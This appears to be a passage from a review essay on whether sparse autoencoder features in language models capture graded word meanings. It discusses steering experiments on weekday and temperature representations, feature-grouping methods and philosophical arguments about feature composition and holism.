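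A smooth change in probabilities is hard to interpret for weekdays. If the model gives Wednesday and Thursday 50% each at the halfway point, the activation could represent a time between them or uncertainty about which day it is. Temperature allows a clearer test because an activation halfway between "cold" and "warm" should make a word like "chilly" more likely than "cold" or "warm". The temperature prompts also include many values between the averages used for steering, whereas no weekday lies between Wednesday and Thursday.

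Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekday circle is seven separate states. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, and steered along it in the same Llama model. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, changed the model's predictions fairly smoothly. Steering at layer 2 barely changed them near each weekday but changed them rapidly in between. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a change near the output translates almost directly into probabilities, while a change in an early layer passes through many more computations that can amplify or suppress it. They didn't steer at layer 19, so their results don't directly contradict those of Bhalla and colleagues, but they do make smooth steering there weaker evidence for a continuous circle.

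Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a small change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven weekdays, and these stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes. Earlier work had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie in stable regions, which suggests that activations between the weekdays are unusual for the model. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands why such regions exist. Part of the pattern comes from the weekday names among the possible outputs, since it weakened but didn't disappear when they excluded those names.

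If the gaps between days are meaningful, some text should produce activations in them. Time of day is an obvious candidate, given the shifts that Engels and colleagues saw. Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with the seven days and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. They saw shifts of at most 6.3° towards neighbouring days, while adjacent days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" also produced shifts of similar size.

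Steering supports the view that the model represents time of day elsewhere. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A shift of the same size along a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours. This is convincing evidence against the time-of-day interpretation, at least for Llama.

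The gaps might instead represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the wording became more balanced, activations moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the circle, and only slightly towards the other day.

Activations from ordinary text didn't fill the gaps between weekdays either. Activations for the same weekday varied widely across 32,799 web excerpts, but most of this variation came from context. When the researchers put all seven weekdays into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one, the spread within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and the activations still formed seven clusters.

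Weekdays are a discrete concept, so these results may not apply to temperature or colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work. But the warning still matters for research on word senses. If a researcher averages the activations for each sense of "space" and draws a smooth curve through the averages, the curve will pass through intermediate points even if no use of the word lies there.

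### Finding groups of features

When one concept is spread over many features, a researcher has to identify which features belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail because two features that together capture a circle may be at right angles, and features for its opposite sides may point in nearly opposite directions.

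If features for the seven days are evenly spaced on a flat circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while days three steps apart have a similarity of −0.90. Engels and colleagues may have succeeded in grouping the weekdays because their features formed a shape more like a cone, in which the largest component of variation was a general intensity that all the days shared. If the shared component is as long as the circular one, the similarities rise to 0.81 for neighbours and 0.05 for days three steps apart. A grouping method can then link all seven days through their neighbours.

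Bhalla and colleagues prefer to group features by when they are active. Counting how often two features are active together can mislead, because both may simply be common or may respond to the same topic. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to separate direct relationships from indirect ones. Each feature i gets a value sᵢ of +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is then

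p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

with the first sum running over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how common feature i is overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how features i and j are related when all the others stay the same. If it is zero, knowing whether j is active gives no further information about i. If it is 0.5, activating j multiplies the odds that i is active by e², or about 7.4, and if it is −0.5, it divides them by the same amount.

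The signs of the couplings indicate how an SAE represents a concept. A small group of features that jointly captures a shape should have mostly positive couplings, because its features are active together. Features that divide a shape into separate patches should have negative couplings, because when one is active, the others are less likely to be. Dilution produces a mixture, so Bhalla and colleagues look for groups with strong couplings of either sign. The model leaves out how strongly features are active, so a researcher studying graded meaning would have to return to the original activation strengths after finding a group.

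They compared the Ising model with four other measures on colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Similarity of direction and correlation of strengths failed to do so. The test was small, with only three features per concept, and doesn't show that the Ising model is better than the simpler measure.

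The researchers then applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. It found groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected group for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery an unreliable workaround. Many features respond to a mixture of things, which obscures which features are active together, and the groups can be no clearer than the SAE's division of the concept.

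Word meanings would probably be harder to recover. An SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million possible feature pairs, and the features for one word's uses may rarely be active in general text. A researcher who finds a group of features for temperature can check it against known temperatures, but has no list of correct positions for the uses of "space".

### Features that occur together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B that are often active on the same token. They measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If two features are each active on 100 tokens and share 50 of them, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. They removed weak links between features, which left separate clusters, and used PCA to plot the feature strengths within individual clusters.

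One cluster of Gemma features is active on "of" in phrases about amounts. A central feature is active in every case, another responds mainly to "some of", and a third responds mainly to "all of". "Many of" and "almost all of" activate the same features, but the "some of" feature is stronger for "many of" and the "all of" feature is stronger for "almost all of". This cluster is a good example of a few features representing a graded meaning through their relative strengths.

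In GPT-2, a cluster of five features covers different uses of "how". The extreme examples include questions ("How did you guys meet?"), degree ("just how difficult this issue is") and manner ("guidelines on how doctors can ethically use"). Uses between these extremes activate several features at once. For instance, "how I train you" could belong to a question or a statement, and its activity is split between the features for each. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such mixtures may represent the model's uncertainty about which reading is correct.

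This cluster comes closest to mapping one word's uses, but it may not show gradations in meaning. At "how", the model hasn't yet processed "I train you", so the mixed activity may only mean that the preceding words leave several continuations open. All ten published examples for the question feature begin with a capital letter, so that feature might partly respond to capitalisation. Measuring activations at the end of each sentence and adding human similarity ratings would help to separate these explanations.

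Similarly, a Gemma cluster for possessives distinguishes named people or groups, generic people such as "plaintiffs", and objects. Activity shifts gradually from one feature to another between these categories. Clarke and colleagues treat the intermediate cases as ambiguous, though a case could also be intermediate because the categories themselves overlap.

Some features are easy to misinterpret outside their cluster. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front. One cluster contains a feature for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second "Tuesday" feature when examined alone. This eighth feature is active alongside any day's feature when the token has no space in front, so a label based on its strongest examples would describe the wrong property.

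Clustering by joint activity can also leave out relevant features. The cluster for months has no feature for May, although the SAE contains one. A Gemma cluster covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one", even though the SAE has a feature for "one" that points strongly in the number-word direction. Jaccard similarity counts only shared activity, so it links features for different weekdays only through another feature, such as the eighth. Ising couplings could in principle link these features because they also detect features that exclude one another.

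In GPT-2, Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features and found that joint activity was less common in larger SAEs, which had fewer and smaller clusters. They suggest that a small SAE might combine a feature for "red" with one for "circle", while a larger SAE has a single feature for "red circle". Clusters caused by ambiguity might instead grow as a larger SAE gains features for more meanings, but Clarke and colleagues haven't tested this. The number of features allowed to be active also seems to matter. In Gemma, an SAE with an average of 22 active features had a similar "of" cluster to one with about 80, but with more distinct categories.

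The same word could therefore have a few features with graded strengths in a small SAE and many narrow features in a large one. The examples also don't show how common such groups are, because Clarke and colleagues chose them from clusters that looked interpretable and found Gemma's clusters less interpretable in general.

### From known scales to word senses

Temperature has a scale that exists independently of the language model. If the activations for 40, 60 and 80 degrees are in the right order, a researcher can be confident that the model represents temperature. The uses of a polysemous word have no such scale, and nobody knows in advance how many dimensions are needed to describe them. Human similarity ratings could substitute for a scale, although raters sometimes disagree.

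Formality is the closest of the nine concepts to a graded word meaning, because its scores come from people's ratings of ordinary sentences. Bhalla and colleagues found that the activations for formality form a line, so a model can represent a property that people judge by degree. However, formality applies to whole sentences and varies along one dimension. The differences between uses of "space" may not reduce to one dimension, or even to a fixed few.

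Most prompts in these studies also change only one thing. "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and "Today it's 41 degrees Fahrenheit outside" differ only in the number, so any difference between their activations must come from it. Sentences about astronauts and teeth differ in topic, grammar and style as well as in the meaning of "space", so a smooth shape in their activations could reflect any of these differences.

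Gupta and colleagues removed the effect of context by putting all seven weekdays into the same excerpt. This doesn't work for word senses, because context determines the sense. Subtracting everything the words around "space" contribute would also remove the difference between outer space and a gap. A better control might be to find sentences on the same topic that use the word differently, such as one about astronauts leaving a space between two storage boxes.

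A word's meaning can be continuous and still have distinct senses. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) describes a view on which a polysemous word occupies a region of a continuous space, with infinitely many possible uses. According to the paper, it seems hard to explain on this view why uses fall into recognisable senses, but uses could form clusters within the region. The weekday results are an example, since the space between two days is continuous but the model seems to leave most of it empty.

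A brief search found no study of whether the uses of a single word form a manifold. The nearest work addresses related questions:

- *Shades of meaning* (2023) found that activations for homonyms and polysemous words are more spread out than those for unambiguous words. It doesn't establish that activations further apart have more different meanings.
- Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, propose that word vectors lie on a "pinched" manifold, where distant regions meet at the points for words with several meanings. They describe the space of all words, in which each word is one point, so their proposal doesn't cover the differences between a word's uses.
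- *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) cites the clusterability results of McCarthy and colleagues as evidence that the uses of some words can't be divided into discrete senses. It recommends representing such a word by a region or a classifier instead of a finite list.

Words whose uses don't fall into clear clusters would be the best candidates for a manifold study. A researcher could collect several hundred natural uses of one such word, have people rate their similarity, and check whether the uses that people place between two groups also have activations between those of the two groups. If the activations formed separate clusters with nothing in between, a few sense-selective features would describe the model well, even if people's judgments were more gradual.

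Steering could then test whether intermediate activations function as intermediate meanings in the model. For "space", an experiment could move an early-layer activation in small steps from the average for outer space to the average for gaps, and record which words the model predicts. If the predictions only shift gradually from "orbit" to "narrow", that could reflect uncertainty between two senses. The evidence for an intermediate meaning would be stronger if a third set of words that suits an expanse between objects, such as "distance", became most likely partway along.

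## Philosophical arguments about features and meaning

If researchers found features that closely followed the uses of "space", those features might be the parts that make up the word's meaning, or they might only be a convenient way to reconstruct the model's activations. Philosophers were arguing about whether word meanings have parts long before language models existed, and Grindrod has applied their arguments to SAEs.

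### Word meanings as sums of features

Grindrod uses the term feature composition view for the idea that a word's meaning consists of features. On this view, "king" might combine features for masculine, royal, leader and head of a family, and context would change the combination. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove ferocious and large from "lion" and add cuddly and soft. The idea goes back at least to 1963, when Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor analysed word meanings into more basic ones. SAEs make the idea worth revisiting because they supply millions of candidate basic meanings, many with sensible labels.

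The view would suit graded meaning. If every use of "space" is a sum of the same features in different proportions, those uses can be more or less similar even though the list of features is fixed.

However, a sum doesn't show whether its parts apply together or are alternatives. A king is both masculine and royal, so both features apply at once. Arora and colleagues describe the vector for "tie" as a weighted sum too, but its parts are alternatives, because a tie is either clothing or a drawn match. If the code for "the space between the planets" includes a feature for astronomy and another for gaps, the phrase could have both meanings or one somewhere between them, or the model may not have resolved which meaning applies.

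### Rebuilding without meaning

There is a quick argument that the feature composition view must be true. An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding features together, so the features must be the activation's parts. If the activation represents a meaning, the features must also be parts of that meaning.

Grindrod answers with an analogy. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of A4 paper and cut each sheet into ten equal columns, many of the columns would be identical, so many words could be rebuilt from a shared stock of strips. Words that share a strip have something in common, perhaps the edge of a letter at the same place on the page, but it has nothing to do with what they mean.

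The analogy defeats the quick argument, but SAE features differ from paper strips in two ways. Many features have a recognisable subject, which Grindrod accepts as some support for the view. Strengthening a feature can also change a model's output in a way that fits the feature's label. Anthropic researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude until the model produced text only about the bridge, including first-person claims to be the bridge. Grindrod points out that such experiments usually push a feature well beyond its normal range. They are therefore good evidence that the feature's direction affects the output, but weaker evidence about what the feature contributes to an ordinary sentence.

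### Definitions and half of "royal"

Fodor later rejected the view he had defended with Katz. He thought the search for definitions had produced few successes beyond "bachelor" and "vixen", and that there was little evidence that children learn basic meanings first and combine them later. He also drew on W. V. O. Quine, who argued that nobody can separate truths about meaning from other truths without circular reasoning.

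A defender can reply that definitions failed because they were too rigid. In older theories, a basic meaning either was or wasn't part of a word's meaning, whereas features contribute by degree, according to how far they shift the word's vector in their direction. Features also come from huge amounts of real text, so the defender doesn't have to rely on intuition about what "king" means. Grindrod mentions Noam Chomsky's response to Quine's objection, which is that whether such truths exist is an empirical question, and Grindrod suggests that features could be the evidence.

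The reply is reasonable, and a study by Erk and colleagues gives it some support. In that study, graded ratings of dictionary senses captured much of how similar people found two uses of a word. But those ratings concerned whole senses, so they don't show that a sense itself has parts.

Fodor's residuum problem is harder to answer. Anything red is coloured, so colour seems to be part of the meaning of "red". The rest of the meaning, the residuum, should then distinguish red from other colours. But anything that picks out red already picks out something coloured, so the colour part is redundant. A residuum without colour doesn't seem to be a possible meaning.

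Vector subtraction always gives an answer, whether or not the answer means anything. If "red" is 0.8 along a colour direction and 0.6 along another direction at right angles to it, removing the colour component leaves a vector of length 0.6. A defender who says the parts needn't be meaningful on their own gives up the claim that they are basic meanings. SAE training also produces a version of Fodor's redundancy, since absorption switches off a general feature where a specific one already covers the case.

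Grindrod extends the problem to degrees, asking what it would mean to halve the strength at which "king" contains royal. He suspects that treating an all-or-nothing notion as a matter of degree creates more impossible meanings, though he doesn't endorse a particular solution.

"Royal" may not be the best example, because it isn't clearly all-or-nothing. In "the king of rock and roll", "king" still means a leader but loses most of its royal meaning. A number is either prime or not, so half of "prime" can't represent a degree. It could still represent uncertainty, if the model can't determine whether a large number is prime.

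A researcher could halve the strength of a model's "royal" feature on the word "king" and look at the predicted continuations, which could help to show what half-strength represents. A shift towards champions and famous singers would suggest a weaker kind of royalty. A mixture of palaces and unrelated topics would look more like uncertainty. If the continuations didn't change until the strength crossed a threshold, that would suggest that the model treats royalty as a category.

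### The features active on "growing"

Grindrod also asks whether the features that SAEs find look like parts of meanings. He returns to "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby Dick*, where four features make a noticeable contribution:

| Feature | Strength, as a share of its own maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of "grow" | 45% |
| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
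| Physical verbs, such as "flexed" in "his knees flexed" | 8% |

He chose this example because so few features were active, which makes it the most favorable case for the feature composition view. The four features describe the word's role in the sentence. But the "grow" feature supplies most of the core meaning, and explaining "growing" with a feature for "grow" does little to define it.

Each percentage is relative to a feature's own maximum, so a feature at 15% could contribute more to the activation than one at 45% if its maximum is much higher.

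At "growing", the model also hasn't yet processed "grim about the mouth". The feature for physical verbs therefore can't be responding to "mouth", nor can the 45% strength of the "grow" feature be a response to "grim". If that strength reflects a figurative use, the evidence must come from the earlier words.

One sentence in a single-layer model is very limited evidence, so Grindrod adds a random sample of 25 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their labels include roofs, the phrase "working on", video compression and pilot credentials. He argues that features this specific are unlikely to be building blocks for other meanings, and that larger SAE dictionaries make the problem worse. Once an SAE has more features than the language has words, its training doesn't favour the most basic ones.

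Matryoshka SAEs are meant to put general features in the smallest group, but in one sample that group includes a feature for programming errors in just-in-time compilation, while the most specific group includes one for the word "the".

The samples show that a typical feature isn't a basic meaning, which is a problem for the view that the whole dictionary is a list of basic meanings. A few hundred of the 16,000 features could still be basic meanings. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) accepts that many features may correspond to concepts, such as Rwanda, but expects others to correspond to whole propositions or to properties of the system itself.

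### Holism

Grindrod prefers holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. "King" means what it does partly because it is close to "queen" and "prince", and its meaning doesn't have to be broken down into a list of components. Grindrod's claim is about the account of meaning built into language models, and he doesn't argue that their success proves this account right for people.

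Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists have no good account of similarity, since two words can be close in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, respond that two spaces represent a word in the same way to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both, whatever its exact position. They also address the worry that a change to one word would disturb every other meaning. In their models, frequent and consistent use makes a word more resistant to change, which limits the instability.

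Features can then be points in the same network as words. A feature's similarity to other features and to words is what matters, and its label is only a rough description. Holism fits well with the conclusion of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), since different sets of features can preserve the same relations.

### Between salt and air conditioning

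Adding features to the network raises what Grindrod calls the problem of countability. Features are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another between any two, and therefore there are infinitely many. He finds it hard to see how they could form a network.

Grindrod's solution is that meaning is less continuous than the space. Gemma 2 2B has features for salt and air conditioning, and we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature exactly halfway between them. In a map of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, the features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall are close together, but nothing meaningful seems to lie between them either. He concludes that the space is really discrete, or at least partly so.

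A holist theory based on nearest neighbours has a problem if meanings are continuous. On a continuous line, no point has a nearest neighbour, because there is always a closer one. Requiring meanings to be countable would not quite solve this, since fractions are countable and there is still another fraction between any two. The theory must either assume gaps between meanings or stop relying on nearest neighbours. It could use comparisons of distance instead, since "A is closer to B than to C" makes sense on a continuous line. Studies of graded ratings already make this kind of comparison, so holism is probably compatible with continuous meanings.

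A continuous space also doesn't give a model infinitely many usable features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) analyses features that a model can read off with a linear calculation, allowing a small error. About k² log m dimensions are enough to store m such features when k are active at once, and the minimum isn't far below that. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it remains finite.

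Salt and air conditioning are also a poor test of graded meaning because their meanings are so far apart. Both features come from the model's first layer, where context has had little chance to change a word's activation. The direction halfway between them does have a natural interpretation if features add up. It represents salt and air conditioning together, as in a text about sea air corroding a cooling unit, rather than a meaning between the two.

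BERT's starting vector for "rock" is a better example of a point between meanings that isn't a meaning itself. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, another paper by Grindrod, lists the vector's nearest neighbours, which include "stone" and "boulder" as well as "pop" and "punk". The vector lies between the geological and musical meanings, and BERT uses it whenever the word appears in its input, but nobody uses "rock" to mean something halfway between the two.

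Closer pairs give different results. Gemma's features for "some of" and "all of" are both active on "many of", whose meaning lies between theirs. A large SAE may have separate features for algebra and geometry, and algebraic geometry is a real subject, though it might not lie between them in the model. Steering between the centres for the days of the week suggests seven separate states, which supports Grindrod. Whether anything meaningful lies between two features seems to depend on the pair.

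In a footnote, Grindrod concedes that some meanings look continuous, such as "tall", whose threshold depends on context. But "tall" arguably has only one sense, so the example doesn't cover graded word meanings, where more than one sense can apply to some degree. In the sentence about dismissing one's inner Gremlin, people gave fairly high ratings to two senses of "dismiss". If sentences like that are common, examples such as salt and air conditioning make meaning look more discrete than it is.

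*Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* accommodates such cases more easily. It combines the view that a word's uses fill a region of continuous space with a rival theory, in which each word has a core meaning that context modifies. A transformer has something like both, because attention changes a word's starting vector without preset limits, which allows infinitely many readings.

This seems to conflict with the claim that meaning is discrete. One could reconcile the two by saying that words and features are separate points while uses vary continuously around them. But SAE features respond to uses, and some may cover only part of a word's range, so we would still have to ask what lies between those features.

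### Discrete grammar and continuous word meaning

In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that language models can be both symbolic and continuous. She illustrates this with the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Increasing its input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.73, but increasing it from 5 to 6 adds only about 0.004. A network can use the middle of the curve for gradual distinctions and the ends for nearly all-or-nothing ones.

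Boleda expects near-discrete behaviour mainly in grammar. She regards word meaning as more continuous, because differences like the one between "fast" and "swift" follow no firm rule. Reference is a partial exception, since a sentence about Elizabeth Blackburn is about either the Nobel laureate or the judge of the same name, never partly about each.

Most of Boleda's evidence comes from interpretability research on grammar. In one translation model, changing a single neuron turned the French for "supported" from past to present tense. Changing another neuron turned "las partes interesadas", the Spanish for "the interested parties", into "los partidos interesados". Boleda presents this as a change of gender but notes that the new phrase can only refer to political parties. Changing the gender neuron therefore also changed the noun's sense, so even a near-discrete unit may not separate grammar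 from word meaning.

If Boleda is right, single features should work better for tense than for the uses of "dismiss". Continuous concepts are spread over many SAE features, which fits this expectation but doesn't test it directly. Boleda also acknowledges that grammar has received much more attention than other areas.

Boleda's definition of "near-discrete" makes the comparison harder to interpret. She applies the term when a small part of the network has a human-interpretable causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information. This measures how concentrated the information is, and gives little indication of whether it comes in steps. A single neuron whose activation rose smoothly with temperature could count as near-discrete, but a sharp distinction between two senses wouldn't count if thousands of neurons shared it. Boleda admits that the definition is fuzzy.

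### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) questions whether features can describe a whole model. Smith separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which Smith considers well supported, holds that some or many of the things a model represents have their own directions. The strong version holds that all or nearly all of them do. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If all this were true, a large enough dictionary of features would completely describe the model.

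Smith questions what could count as a single meaning. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and it is unclear whether a model should have a feature for each or treat one as a variation of the other. Smith also asks whether any English word has only one meaning. Requiring one meaning per feature assumes that someone has already decided where the senses of a word like "dismiss" divide.

Smith also argues that a feature's meaning depends on what the network does with it. In some small models, certain features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural within a particular computation, although the examples that activated them most strongly in general text suggested a more specific meaning.

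The philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation raises the most far-reaching doubt about whether features can match graded meanings. A chess program may choose the better move by searching a huge number of positions, but no part of the program has to contain the reasons why the move is better. Similarly, a language model could respond to the uses of "dismiss" in a graded way through many separate computations, without any feature or group of features that represents the gradation. Its answers about how similar two uses are might then match people's ratings even if no layer's activations did.

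In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong", mainly because using features to explain understanding leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands it. This is a strong objection to using features to explain understanding, but a feature can track the uses of a word without explaining how the model understands them. Smith still sees SAEs as useful for exploration and approximation, and reports that belief in the strong hypothesis is now much less common.

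### What "correspond" means

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* says that a system implements a theory of meaning when its objects, structures and processes correspond to those in the theory. People who accept this can still disagree about what counts as corresponding.

The three uses on the circle show how people can accept the same measurements and still judge the correspondence between features and meanings differently. Each use has its own feature, and the directions of the features reflect how similar the uses are. Someone who expects meanings to have parts will see no correspondence, because each use has only one feature, while a holist will see a good one, because the relations between the features match those between the uses. Smith would want to know what the rest of the network does with those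 features.

The word "feature" raises a similar problem. Smith counts the circles that Engels and colleagues found as evidence against the strong hypothesis, because each one needs two dimensions. But Smith also points out that a vaguer definition of "feature" could make the hypothesis consistent with the circles. No experiment can settle whether the hypothesis is true until someone defines "feature" precisely. The same applies to the claim that word meaning is "near-discrete", because the term could refer to concentrated information or to values that come in steps.

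Other disagreements are empirical. Researchers can check whether the uses of a word that people place between two senses also have activations between those of the two senses. They can take two neighbouring features from a small SAE, look in a larger one for features whose directions lie between them, and ask people whether the passages that activate those features are intermediate in meaning. That would be a fairer test of Grindrod's claim about gaps than the example of salt and air conditioning. They could test Boleda's contrast by counting how many features they have to remove before a model loses the past tense, and how many before it stops distinguishing the senses of "dismiss".
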